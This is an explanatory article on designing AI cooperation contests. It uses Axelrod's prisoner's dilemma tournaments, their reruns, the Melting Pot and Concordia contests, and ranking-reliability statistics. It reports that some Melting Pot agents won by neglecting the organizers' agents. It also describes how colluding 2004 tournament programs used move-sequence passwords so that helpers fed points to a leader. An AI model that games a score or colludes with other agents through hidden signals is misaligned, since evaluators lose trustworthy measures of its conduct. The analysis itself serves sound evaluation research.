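# What strategy tournaments and forecasting competitions teach about designing AI cooperation contests

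## What does a contest measure, and when does its ranking hold elsewhere?

AI researchers often compare systems by holding a contest. An organizer publishes tasks and a scoring rule, entrants submit programs or predictions, and the organizer ranks them. Game theorists, statisticians and roboticists used this format for decades before modern language models existed. Since 2023, researchers have used it to test whether an AI agent can cooperate with partners it has never met. Producing a ranking is easier than finding out whether it reflects the entrants' ability or only the particulars of one test. Much of the evidence on this question comes from the older contests.

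### Four older kinds of contest and two new ones

In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited academics and computer hobbyists to submit programs for the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD). In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing each other's choice. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0.

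Game theorists call these payoffs *R* (reward, 3), *P* (punishment, 1), *T* (temptation, 5) and *S* (sucker's payoff, 0). Two inequalities make the game a dilemma. The first, *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, means that defecting scores more in any single round whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The second, 2*R* > *T* + *S*, means that two players who cooperate steadily, earning 3 points a round each, do better than two who take turns exploiting each other, who average 2.5. The IPD is a simple mixed-motive game, in which players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

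In Axelrod's two round-robin tournaments, every program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, won both.

In forecasting tournaments, people or programs assign probabilities to future events, and the organizers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. RoboCup is a yearly robotics competition, best known for football matches between robot teams. Kaggle is a company that hosts online competitions in which entrants predict hidden values in a dataset.

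The two AI cooperation contests borrow from all of these. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 contest, in which entrants trained agents for four simulated worlds and the organizers then placed those agents among unfamiliar ones. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2024 Concordia Contest, in which 25 teams submitted agents that had to haggle, form alliances and organize strikes in text.

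| Contest | Who else plays | Score | What entrants cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPD tournament | The other entries and a copy of itself | Average payoff | The other programs |
| Forecasting tournament | Nobody | Accuracy of the probabilities | The outcomes, which lie in the future |
| RoboCup football | The opposing team | Match results | How the opposing team will play |
| Kaggle competition | Nobody | A formula, fixed in advance | The true answers for the test data |
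| Melting Pot | Copies of the entrant's agents, plus the organizers' agents | Average reward of the entrant's own agents | The final scenarios and the strangers in them |
| Concordia | The same, then rival finalists | Elo rating | The final scenarios and the strangers in them |

### The parts of a contest

An organizer has to choose the tasks, the opponent pool (the other players an entry is scored against), the scoring rule, the method for turning scores into a ranking, the feedback entrants get during the contest, and the material to keep secret.

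*Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024) advises organizers to pick one primary question and express it in one objective metric. If they combine several questions into one number, entrants may improve whichever component is easiest and neglect the rest. *How to Host a Data Competition* (2019) points out that the metric has to exist before the contest opens, so the host can't use what they learn from the entries to improve it.

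How to rank entrants is a separate design decision. Melting Pot's organizers averaged rewards across scenarios. Concordia's organizers judged that raw scores from different scenarios couldn't be compared, so they used Elo, a rating computed from wins and losses, in which the difference between two entrants' ratings predicts each one's chance of winning.

Contests usually give feedback through a public leaderboard, which shows a running ranking. Entrants use it to adjust their next submission, so their entries come to depend on the data meant to test them, as *The Ladder* (2015) explains. The standard remedy is to split the test data, using one part for the public leaderboard and the other for a private leaderboard that decides the prizes. More generally, a held-out test consists of tasks, data or partners that entrants cannot see while they build their entries. Axelrod similarly did not tell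 entrants in his second tournament how long the matches would last, so nobody could plan a safe defection for the final round.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

A ranking generalizes to new conditions if a second contest, held under those conditions, would put the same entrants in roughly the same order. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for programs that learn from tables containing text, formalizes this by treating its datasets as a random draw from a much larger population. It examines how well its ranking would match the ranking from a second, independent draw and the ranking on the whole population. Nobody can compute the population ranking, but a finite test's ranking is, on average, closer to it than to another finite test's ranking. The agreement between two tests therefore gives a lower bound on how closely either one matches the population ranking.

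Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the agreement. For *n* entrants, let *d* be the difference between an entrant's two ranks. The formula in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Spearman coefficient of rank correlation* is

*r* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

It runs from +1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones. Suppose five entrants compete twice:

| Entrant | First contest | Second contest | *d*² |
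|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so *r* = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem, because five entrants can finish in 120 orders and 21 of those agree with the first contest at least this well. A random order would therefore reach 0.6 or higher more than one time in six. The coefficient also gives no special weight to first place. Swapping only A and B gives an *r* of 0.9, and so does swapping only D and E, although only the first swap changes who gets the prize.

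Some papers, including *STRABLE*, instead use Kendall's tau, which counts how many pairs keep their order and how many change it. Three of the ten pairs in the table change order (A and B, C and D, C and E), so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Tau and Spearman coefficients are on different scales, so their values are not directly comparable.

### Skill, luck and the winner's next score

Why would two rankings differ when the entrants are the same? Psychologists who design tests have a simple model for this, which *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing* sets out: an observed score is a true score plus an error. For a contest, call them skill and luck. Reliability is then the share of the variance in scores that comes from skill:

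reliability = variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of luck).

If luck is independent from one contest to the next, reliability also equals the expected correlation between the scores of two repeats, so organizers can estimate it directly by running the contest twice.

Take a field with an average score of 50, in which skill contributes a variance of 60 and luck a variance of 40. Reliability is 0.6. The winner scores 70. People with high scores tend to have had good luck as well as high skill, and the best estimate of the winner's next score is

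50 + 0.6 × (70 − 50) = 62.

The winner's expected score falls even though the winner's skill is the same, because luck in the next contest will be new and averages zero. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It doesn't overturn a ranking by itself, since a runner-up who scored 68 should expect 60.8, still 1.2 points behind the winner's expected score. But that gap is small compared with the standard deviation of luck, which is more than 6 points, so the two could easily trade places.

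A larger test set reduces the role of luck in the ranking. Escalante and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for classification contests: reserve at least 100/*E* test examples, where *E* is the likely winner's error rate. For an error rate of 10%, that means 1,000 examples and a standard error of about one percentage point, which is still larger than the gap between the top entries in many contests.

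### Four ways to repeat a contest

What counts as luck depends on which conditions of the contest the organizer would be willing to change. There are at least four such conditions, and a ranking can stay the same when one of them changes but shift when another does.

The mildest test of a ranking is to rerun the contest with a new random seed, which changes only the random numbers inside the programs or the game. Even then, the winner can change. Axelrod's published result came from a single run. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran the tournament 25,000 times with the surviving 63 programs and the same match lengths. Tit for Tat came first in about 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen in about 31%.

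**New tasks.** The organizer draws fresh questions, images or games of the same general kind. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, kept 80 of their 240 teamwork tasks private for this purpose and found that each model scored about the same on the public and private tasks. This is reassuring, but the same team built the private tasks in the same way, so another team's teamwork tasks would be a stricter test.

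**New partners.** The game stays the same but the other players change. Smith and colleagues rightly treat this separately from new tasks. An agent may understand a negotiation well and still fail with a stubborn counterpart.

Whether a ranking holds in a later year is closest to what its users care about, but it is also the hardest to interpret because tasks, tools and entrants all change at once. The entrants have also read the previous year's results. Knight and colleagues note that many programs in Axelrod's second tournament resembled Tit for Tat, or were suited to partners like it, because its win in the first tournament was already famous.

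Adding tasks to a contest does not make up for having too few of something else that affects the scores, such as the software each model runs with. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines leaderboards for AI agents that consist of a language model and a scaffold, the software that manages the model's memory and tools. The reliability of the rankings was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold. When the same scores were used to rank the models alone, so that a lucky match with a scaffold counted as noise, reliability fell to between 0.148 and 0.841. Adding infinitely many tasks of the same kind would have raised the figures for models by no more than about 0.10, because there were too few scaffolds.

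Hardy and colleagues did not study partners, but their formula carries over naturally if partners take the place of scaffolds:

reliability = *S* / (*S* + *T*/*n* + *P*/*m* + *E*/(*nm*)).

Here *S* is the variance in general skill, *T* is the variance that arises because some entrants suit some tasks better than others, *P* is the corresponding variance for partners, and *E* is the remaining variance. The contest has *n* tasks and *m* groups of partners. If *S* and *P* both equal 1, reliability with a single group of partners cannot exceed 0.5, however many tasks the organizer adds. With four groups, the limit rises to 0.8.

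### Three things an entrant can overfit to

Unlike luck, which no one causes, overfitting occurs when an entrant gains score, deliberately or not, from peculiarities of the test that do not recur outside it. Entrants can overfit to three targets, which call for different remedies.

Overfitting to the test material means tuning an entry to the particular questions, data or opponents in the test. An entrant who resubmits fifty times and keeps the version that scores best on the public leaderboard is overfitting, even without seeing any test answers. Testing on fresh held-out material reveals the overfitting, because the gain disappears.

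An entrant can also overfit to the scoring formula. Keeping the held-out test secret doesn't prevent this, because the test uses the same public formula. In the Melting Pot contest, the score counted only the rewards of the entrant's own agents, and Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the organizers' agents badly off. An organizer can detect such overfitting by recomputing the ranking from the same recorded games with a different, equally defensible formula.

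Overfitting to the organizers' taste means gaining score by matching what the organizers are known to count as good play. Organizers have to decide what counts as cooperation. When Smith and colleagues designed their scenarios, they sorted strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones, modelled the partners on their own intuitions about common human behaviour, and explained the protocol to entrants. They describe the evaluation as a way of communicating the designers' preferences, so some fitting to taste is intended. It becomes overfitting when a second group of organizers, with a different but reasonable idea of cooperation, would rank the same agents differently. New scenarios or a new formula chosen by the original team cannot reveal this, so other people have to design the test.

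### Why cooperation is harder to test than image classification

Generalization is less of a problem in image classification contests than in strategy tournaments, because the correct label for a photograph doesn't depend on who else enters. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reviews ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and concludes that error rates there do not carry over reliably to other collections. The rankings carry over better, since models that do well on ImageNet tend to do well elsewhere too.

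In a game, the opponent pool can reverse a ranking, as a comparison of Tit for Tat with a program that always defects shows. In a ten-round match with the IPD payoffs, Tit for Tat earns 30 points against either a program that always cooperates or another Tit for Tat. The defector earns 50 against the cooperator but only 14 against Tit for Tat, with 5 points in the opening round and 1 in each of the other nine. In any pool of ten opponents drawn from these two types, Tit for Tat therefore averages 30. The defector averages 46.4 if nine of the ten always cooperate and 17.6 if only one does. It outscores Tit for Tat when the pool has at least five unconditional cooperators and loses when it has four or fewer, so neither program is better independent of the pool.

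Language models' scores also depend on their teammates. Wu and colleagues tested each model in a team with a well-behaved teammate and again with one who caused trouble, for example by withholding a key fact. Scores fell by 20.2 points for the least affected model and 46.6 for the most affected. The researchers scripted the difficult teammate's lines in advance so that every model had the same experience. This removes a good deal of luck, but it also means that each model is tested against characters the researchers wrote.

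Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) warn in *Melting Pot 2.0* that unless researchers test agents with unfamiliar partners, they may mistake the agents' overfitting to one another's behaviour for progress. Each test scenario combines a substrate, meaning the rules and setting of a game, with a particular set of background agents that the organizers place in it. In resident mode, the agents under test, called focal agents, are the majority, and the scenario tests whether their cooperation survives a few strangers. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to fit in with other agents' conventions. An agent can do well in one mode and poorly in the other.

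Organizers still have to choose which unfamiliar partners to use. An organizer who wants more photographs can collect them, but there is no agreed population of partners to sample from. Organizers can write the background agents themselves, in which case their own taste influences the test, or they can have the submitted agents play one another, which is called cross-play. Axelrod's round robin was almost entirely cross-play, so each program's score depended on who else entered.

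## Did Tit for Tat win because it was good or because of who entered?

For the first of his two tournaments, Axelrod invited researchers from five disciplines, most of whom had published on game theory, and received 14 programs. The field also included Random, which cooperates half the time. Each match lasted 200 rounds, so two programs that always cooperate would earn 600 points each, and two that always defect would earn 200 each. Axelrod ran the round robin five times and averaged the scores. Tit for Tat, which Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto had submitted, won with an average of 504 points.

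The second tournament drew 62 entries from six countries, many of them from computer hobbyists, and Random brought the field to 63. This time Axelrod told entrants only that each round had a 0.346% chance of being the last. In practice he drew five match lengths in advance and used them for every pairing. His report lists four of them (63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds) and an average of 151, from which Knight and colleagues infer that the fifth was 156. The rules allowed anyone to enter Tit for Tat, but only Rapoport did, and it won again. It averaged 434.73 points a match, against 433.88 for the runner-up.

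Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, attributed this success to four properties. Tit for Tat is nice, meaning it never defects first. It also retaliates at once, forgives after a single retaliation, and is clear enough for an opponent to work out. He called the strategy a very robust rule, but also proved that when future rounds matter enough, no strategy is best against every possible opponent.

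### How one more entry can change the winner

Suppose only three programs enter a round robin: Tit for Tat, one that always defects, and one that always cooperates. Each plays a 200-round match against each of the others and against a copy of itself, with Axelrod's payoffs.

Tit for Tat earns 600 points against the cooperator and 600 against its own copy. Against the defector, it earns nothing in the first round and 1 point in each of the other 199. The defector earns 204 points in that match, 200 against its own copy and 1,000 against the cooperator.

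| Program | Total with three entries | Total after a second Tit for Tat enters |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 600 + 199 + 600 = 1,399 | 1,999 |
| Always defect | 204 + 200 + 1,000 = 1,404 | 1,608 |
| Always cooperate | 600 + 0 + 600 = 1,200 | 1,800 |

The defector wins the three-way contest by 5 points. When a second person submits Tit for Tat, the defector drops from first to last, even though the original three programs are unchanged. Programs that cooperate with the new copy each score 600 points against it, while the defector scores only 204.

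The organizer's smaller decisions also affect who wins. If programs don't play their own copies, the defector wins the larger contest as well, by 1,408 to 1,399. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is 4.9 instead of 5, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the defector's total in the three-way contest falls to about 1,384 and Tit for Tat wins.

A field this small exaggerates the effect of a program's match against its own copy. With 63 programs, one such match counts for little, and Knight and colleagues found that Tit for Tat won Axelrod's second tournament with or without these matches. But the result of the first tournament, with 15 programs, depended on a single opponent.

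### The opponent that decided the first tournament

The eight nice programs in the first tournament, counting those that defected only in the last few rounds, took the top eight places. They earned about 600 points from one another, so their order depended on how they did against the other seven programs, mostly the two that Axelrod called kingmakers.

The more important kingmaker was a program called Downing. It estimated how often its opponent cooperated after a cooperation and after a defection, then chose the moves it expected to give the best long-run score. It initially assumed that its opponent wouldn't respond to its moves, so it defected in the first two rounds. From Tit for Tat's responses, it learned that defecting lowered its long-run score, and Tit for Tat scored 597 points against it. A program by Tideman and Chieruzzi scored 601 against Downing, and the other six nice programs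 scored between 158 and 309.

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reprint the full table of match scores from Axelrod's tournament, so readers can remove an entrant and recompute the averages. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who entered Tit for Tat.) Without Downing's entry, Nydegger's program, which actually came third, would have won with an average of 509 points to Tit for Tat's 498.

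Axelrod identified three other programs that would have beaten Tit for Tat if they had been added to that field. One was a version of Downing with more optimistic starting assumptions. Another was Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Axelrod had sent it to prospective entrants as a sample submission, but none of them submitted it.

Rapoport and colleagues kept the same 15 programs but changed the tournament format. They split the programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit for Tat reached the final 42.1% of the time, more often than any other program, but won only 11.0% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0%, and one by Stein and Rapoport won 24.8%.

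This is weaker evidence against Tit for Tat than it looks. Both of those programs beat it 600 to 595, exactly the score a player gets by cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two. They could do this because they knew the match length. In a final between nice programs, those 5 points often decide the winner. Match lengths were unknown in the second tournament, which removed that advantage, so the reanalysis has little bearing on Tit for Tat's second win.

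Their other change was to rank the programs by matches won instead of points. Tit for Tat then comes last, because it never defects more often than its opponent has and so can't win a match. The correlation between the two rankings was about −0.10 in Axelrod's first tournament, and −0.45 in a 2004 contest with 223 programs. Rapoport and colleagues point out that chess and football tournaments count wins. But in a prisoner's dilemma, counting wins removes the reason to cooperate, since a program that always defects can never lose a match. Axelrod had also told entrants to maximize points, so counting wins afterwards judges their programs by a goal they weren't given.

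It is unclear whether the first result would survive a rerun, because the tournament's code is lost. Un peu de math's *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament* (2019), a post on a mathematics and programming blog, describes an attempt to rebuild all 15 programs from Axelrod's written descriptions. Over 500 repetitions, a program by Grofman came first and Tit for Tat came eighth. This doesn't prove that Axelrod's published ranking was wrong, because some of the descriptions are vague and an error in rebuilding the Downing program alone could reorder the leaders. The top eight programs were the same as in Axelrod's ranking, but in a different order.

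### What the second tournament's entrants had read

Axelrod (1980) explains in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that the 62 entrants to the second tournament could design their programs around the lessons of the first. They had a detailed analysis of it, including the programs that would have won, and they knew that everyone else had it too. Axelrod had also sent most entrants to the first tournament an account of a preliminary tournament in which Tit for Tat came second.

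Some readers of the report concluded that they should be nice and forgiving, and 39 of the 62 entries were nice. Others concluded that if the field was going to be nice and forgiving, they should take advantage of it.

A program called Tester defected in the first round. If the opponent ever retaliated, Tester cooperated and then played Tit for Tat for the rest of the game. Otherwise it cooperated twice and then defected every other round. Because Tester never defected twice in a row against Tit for Two Tats, Tit for Two Tats never retaliated, and it earned about 225 points less from Tester than Tit for Tat did. Tit for Two Tats, entered by the biologist John Maynard Smith, finished 24th, although it would have won the earlier tournament, which had the same payoffs.

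Tester itself finished only 46th. The exploiters hurt the forgiving programs without gaining much themselves, and Tit for Tat came through between them.

A field of this kind suited Tit for Tat because its score is almost the same as the score its opponents earn against it. It defects only in reply to a defection, so it can never finish a match ahead of its opponent or more than 5 points behind. Every entrant who expected to meet Tit for Tat and wrote a program to do well against it therefore also unintentionally raised Tit for Tat's score. Axelrod wrote that part of its success might be that other rules "anticipate its presence and are designed to do well with it."

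Axelrod's views influenced the scores by affecting which opponents the strategies faced. This was not quite overfitting to the organizer's taste, because the scoring formula counted payoffs and gave no points for niceness. But an organizer who publishes an account of good play before a second contest changes which strategies the entrants will face, even if the formula is neutral.

Axelrod tested how much Tit for Tat's win depended on the mix of entries. He found that an entry's scores against five of the programs predicted its overall average very well, so he used the five as representatives of larger groups. He then calculated the results of six hypothetical tournaments. In five of them, he multiplied the weight of a different group by five, and in the sixth he did the same with the part of the scores that the five programs did not explain. Tit for Tat won five of the six. A program by Robert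 Leyland, which had finished 49th in the real tournament, won the other.

He also simulated a thousand generations in which successful programs became more common and unsuccessful ones died out, and Tit for Tat never lost its lead. Both exercises are useful checks, but they only change the proportions of programs already entered, so neither adds an opponent written by someone who hadn't read the first report.

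### Running the second tournament 25,000 times

The programs from the second tournament survive as Fortran code on a University of Michigan website, but Axelrod's final tournament code does not. Knight and colleagues made the old programs compile again and connected them to Axelrod-Python, an open-source library for such tournaments, without rewriting the strategies. This made their 25,000 reruns possible.

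Tit for Tat had the highest average score, 2.878 points a round against 2.861 for Otto Borufsen's program (k42r in the code). Tit for Tat won 63.2% of the 25,000 runs and Borufsen's program won 31.4%. Seven other programs won at least once, including Leyland's, which came first in about 200 runs although it had placed 49th in 1980.

Most of the ranking held up. Forty of the 63 programs changed rank, usually by one to three places, but two moved by ten. One of those two, Danny Champion's program, fell from second to 12th. It was supposed to count how often its opponent had cooperated, and to defect only against opponents who did so less than 60% of the time. The code never set this counter to zero, so the count from one match could carry over into the next. Knight and colleagues corrected the bug for their reruns. They couldn't establish whether it had affected the 1980 scores, because the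 original software may have run each match separately. The program's original second place may have depended on how the software restarted between matches.

Scores against the five representative opponents again predicted the overall averages well, with a regression explaining 95.7% of the variance in the new averages. Knight and colleagues compare this with an original figure of 0.979, but Axelrod's book gives 0.979 as the correlation. Its square, the share of variance explained, is 0.96, so the two results are practically the same.

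So five opponents would have separated the entries much as the full field of 63 did. Three of those five were nice, so every nice entry earned the full score from them. Among the leaders, the differences that the five could explain came from the other two, Tester and Tranquilizer. Tranquilizer cooperated for a while and then slipped in occasional defections. Axelrod's second tournament had more than four times as many programs as his first, but a couple of opponents again accounted for much of the difference among the best entries.

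### Adding opponents Axelrod never had

Knight and colleagues next asked what would have happened if a few more people had entered. They added 209 other strategies from the library to the original field one, two, three and four at a time, in every possible combination, which makes almost 79 million line-ups. An entry's total is the sum of its match scores, so they could calculate the totals for every line-up from one large tournament.

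| Strategies added | Tit for Tat wins | Borufsen's program wins | A newcomer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.8% |

They read the 84.7% as a rise in Tit for Tat's chances, presumably from the 63.2% in the reruns, but the 84.7% is a share of line-ups and the 63.2% is a share of random seeds. With one strategy added, the percentages correspond to 177, 31 and 1 of the 209 line-ups, which implies that each line-up had a single winner, decided on averaged scores. Tit for Tat is certain to win the original field on averaged scores. The better reading is that 32 of the 209 newcomers would have kept Tit for Tat from winning by entering alone, and that another original entry would have won each time.

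The recovery with four newcomers is odd, and Knight and colleagues don't explain it. The general level of these figures is probably more reliable than their pattern.

A more pointed test used the strategies from a tournament that the biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin published in 2012. They ran it to try out zero-determinant strategies, which had been discovered that year. A player using one can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does. Some are extortionate and secure the larger share of any gains, while others are generous. A generous one called ZD-GTFT-2 won Stewart and Plotkin's tournament of 13 strategies.

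When Knight and colleagues added Stewart and Plotkin's strategies to Axelrod's second field, ZD-GTFT-2 came first again. Borufsen's program was second, and Generous Tit for Tat, which sometimes lets a defection go unpunished, was third. Tit for Tat itself was fourth. The field stayed cooperative with the extra strategies, as the average rate of cooperation fell only from 75% to about 73%.

Noise hurt Tit for Tat more. Knight and colleagues reran the original field with a 1% chance of each move flipping to its opposite. Two copies of Tit for Tat normally cooperate forever, but after one flipped move they take turns defecting, which cuts their average from 3 points a round to 2.5. Another flip can lock them into mutual defection at 1 point a round. A 151-round match has 302 moves, so about three should flip. Borufsen's program, which includes routines for escaping both patterns, finished tenth,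 ahead of Tit for Tat. The winner cooperated slightly less than the field as a whole. Knight and colleagues concede that the comparison is a little unfair, because many entrants would have prepared for errors if the rules had mentioned them.

Finally, they put all 272 strategies into one tournament. Tit for Tat was nowhere near the top.

| Field | Tit for Tat's rank | Borufsen's rank |
|---|---|---|
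| Axelrod's published result, 63 programs | 1 | 3 |
| Average of 25,000 reruns | 1 | 2 |
| With Stewart and Plotkin's strategies added | 4 | 2 |
| Original 63, 1% noise | below 10 | 10 |
| 272 strategies, no noise | below 16 | 16 |
| 272 strategies, 5% noise | 69 | 21 |

With 1% noise, Tit for Tat came 70th of the 272. Borufsen's program was the best of Axelrod's entries in the large field without noise. At 1% noise, the best was a program that had finished 47th in 1980, and at 5%, one that had finished 36th. Knight and colleagues suggest that some of these designs were too elaborate for the stable, cooperative field of the original tournament, and that their added complexity helped only once there were errors and more unusual opponents.

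### Strategies trained to beat the pool

In the 272-strategy tournament without noise, strategies that no person had designed move by move took 11 of the top 13 places. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) describe how they made them in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The most successful is a lookup table that lists a reply for each of the 64 possible combinations of the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and its own last two. In each of 500 generations, an evolutionary algorithm scored 40 such tables against a large collection of opponents, kept the best ten and produced variants of them.

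Harper and colleagues ran their own tournament 50,000 times with 176 strategies. Trained strategies took the top 11 places, and Tit for Tat never won.

Much of the trained strategies' advantage may be specific to that pool of opponents, because they trained against many of the same strategies that they later met in the tournament. Harper and colleagues say that the best settings depend on the opponents, and that the leaders sometimes change places as the library grows. Most of the training took place before the library contained DBS, a strategy that other researchers had designed by hand to cope with errors. With 5% noise, DBS beat all the trained strategies, including those trained with noise.

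The results with one added entry are even worse for the trained strategies. None of the 209 newcomers could win Axelrod's tournament when added on its own, even though they included the leaders of the large field. The lookup table beats Tit for Tat among 272 strategies, but among 64 it loses to Tit for Tat or another original entry. Both programs do best when either the program or its opponents were designed with the other in mind.

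### Is Tit for Tat hard to unseat?

Knight and colleagues defend the original result by arguing that Tit for Tat is difficult to displace as long as Axelrod's entries make up most of the field. This is true when a few random strategies are added, but it is a modest claim, because four newcomers among 67 programs leave 94% of the field unchanged. Even then, Tit for Tat lost in about a quarter of those line-ups. Stewart and Plotkin's strategies pushed it down to fourth while Axelrod's entries still made up more than four fifths of the field. Tit for Tat's rank depends on which strategies join, which a count of the original entries does not capture.

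In a post announcing the study, Knight and colleagues conclude more harshly that Tit for Tat's persistence is a sign that it was not strong and that the environment happened to suit it, and that generalizing from the tournament is a mistake. Their point about the environment is well supported, but their verdict on Tit for Tat goes a little too far. The other entrants faced nearly the same opponents, had read the same report and were free to copy the favourite, yet none of them did better on average. Tit for Tat was a very good program for that field. However, its earlier success had helped to create the field, so its second win does not independently confirm the first.

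Axelrod's broader advice has held up better than Tit for Tat, though not all of it. When the first tournament was rebuilt, a different program won, but the eight nice programs, those that never defect first, still ranked highest. Harper and colleagues' best strategies also never defect first, although nobody built in that rule, and they retaliate quickly. Axelrod's advice to keep strategies simple has held up less well, because the top strategies in the large fields are mostly complicated. The value of niceness also depends on conditions, since in the noisy rerun of Axelrod's own field, the winner cooperated in 61% of its moves and Tit for Tat in 70%.

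## How did colluding teams win the 2004 and 2005 tournaments?

Tit for Tat's success in Axelrod's tournaments depended on programs that other people had written. In 2004, a team from the University of Southampton won a new tournament by supplying its own helpful opponents.

Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao organized two competitions to mark twenty years since Axelrod's book. The first was in July 2004 and the second in April 2005, according to *Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the book about them. Both used Axelrod's payoffs. *Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination within a Noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament*, by the Southampton team of Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2006), describes two changes to his rules. Some leagues had noise, or random errors in the moves, and one person could enter several programs.

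### A password made of moves

The programs couldn't send each other messages, but each could see the other's moves, so a fixed series of opening moves could serve as a password. Every Southampton program began each match with a set sequence of cooperations and defections, whatever its opponent did. The team's leader used one sequence and its helpers another.

A helper that recognized another helper or the leader cooperated for the rest of the match. When paired with a helper, the leader then defected every round and collected 5 points each time. Helpers always defected against any other player, while the leader cooperated twice to repair any damage from the opening sequence, then played Tit for Tat.

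Suppose 40 people each enter Tit for Tat, and another person enters a leader and ten helpers. Each match lasts 200 rounds, every program also plays a copy of itself, and the team loses no points by signaling.

| Program | Against the 40 honest programs | Against the leader | Against the ten helpers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 24,000 | 600 | 10,000 | 34,600 |
| Honest program | 24,000 | 600 | 1,990 | 26,590 |
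| Helper | 8,160 | 0 | 6,000 | 14,160 |

The leader wins by about 8,000 points. Half of the margin comes from the leader scoring 400 more points against each helper than it would in a cooperative match. The other half comes from every honest program scoring 401 fewer points against each helper than it would in such a match.

If all 11 of the team's programs had played Tit for Tat, every program would have tied at 30,600 points. The scheme raises the leader's score by 4,000 points and lowers each helper's by more than 16,000. The team's average is about 16,000, far below the honest programs' score, but the prize goes to the best single program.

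### How long should the signal be?

A long signal leaves the leader fewer rounds to exploit its helpers, but a stranger may play a short one by accident. The team uses two of the 2^*L* possible sequences of *L* moves. Averaged over all choices of sequence, the chance that a stranger matches neither is 1 − 2/2^*L*, which is 75% for three moves and 98% for seven. When Rogers and colleagues tested their team against 18 well-known strategies in games without noise, the leader did best with a signal of about seven moves.

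Noise makes long signals unreliable. Two teammates recognize each other only if both play their *L*-move sequences without an error, which has probability (1 − *p*)^(2*L*) if each move flips with probability *p*. At 10% noise, the probability is 53% for three-move sequences but only 23% for seven-move sequences. The best length in the tests dropped to three moves at that noise level.

The team took its solution from communications engineering. An error-correcting code adds redundant symbols to a message so that the receiver can reconstruct it even if a few symbols arrive wrong. Rogers and colleagues compared several such codes at 10% noise, in a field of 18 players that included a leader and four helpers. The last column shows the leader's score divided by that of an ordinary Tit for Tat player in the same tournament.

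| Signal | Moves used | Chance of telling a stranger from a teammate | Chance that teammates recognize each other | Leader's score relative to Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3 | 75% | 53% | 1.14 |
| Hamming code, corrects one error | 7 | 88% | 72% | 1.18 |
| BCH code, corrects three errors | 15 | 94% | 89% | 1.22 |

The longest signal worked best, because its accuracy was worth more than the rounds it cost.

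A team could win without a strong player as its leader. The leader's default strategy, Tit for Tat, came only sixth when the 18 strategies played a noisy tournament without the team. With three helpers and the BCH code, the team won more than 96% of tournaments at every noise level from 0 to 20%.

### The results in 2004 and 2005

The 2004 standard league had no noise and contained 223 strategies. Southampton programs took the top three places, with 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points. GRIM, a standard strategy that cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects forever, came fourth with 100,611.

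It is unclear how many of the 223 entries were Southampton's. Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, count 112 but aren't sure that all of them colluded. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, give 60 out of 233. Rogers and colleagues say only that they entered several teams and that the leader of the largest one won. On either count, the team supplied at least a quarter of every program's opponents. This also affected the ranking below the top three. Slany and Kienreich suspect that GRIM did so well because helpers were so common, and a program that immediately stops cooperating with a helper loses the fewest points to it.

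Slany and Kienreich, who both worked in Graz, Austria, had entered teams of their own, with a leader called Godfather and helpers called Hitmen. Godfather and a Hitman repeated a three-move exchange at varying intervals instead of relying on one opening signal, so that an unrelated strategy that matched the signal by chance couldn't exploit a Hitman for long. Godfather lost between 5 and 9 points on each exchange.

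Slany and Kienreich's Godfather came sixth in 2004, behind an improved Tit for Tat that they had entered as an ordinary program. After asking by e-mail whether open teams would be allowed, they had also submitted an "emperor" with 11,110 numbered clones, but the organizers admitted only one clone. Slany and Kienreich calculate that 100 more helpers would have raised Godfather's score from 96,291 points to 196,291, against 137,057 for the best Southampton program. They present this as evidence that their team was more efficient, but it is better evidence that the number of helpers mattered more than anything the leaders did.

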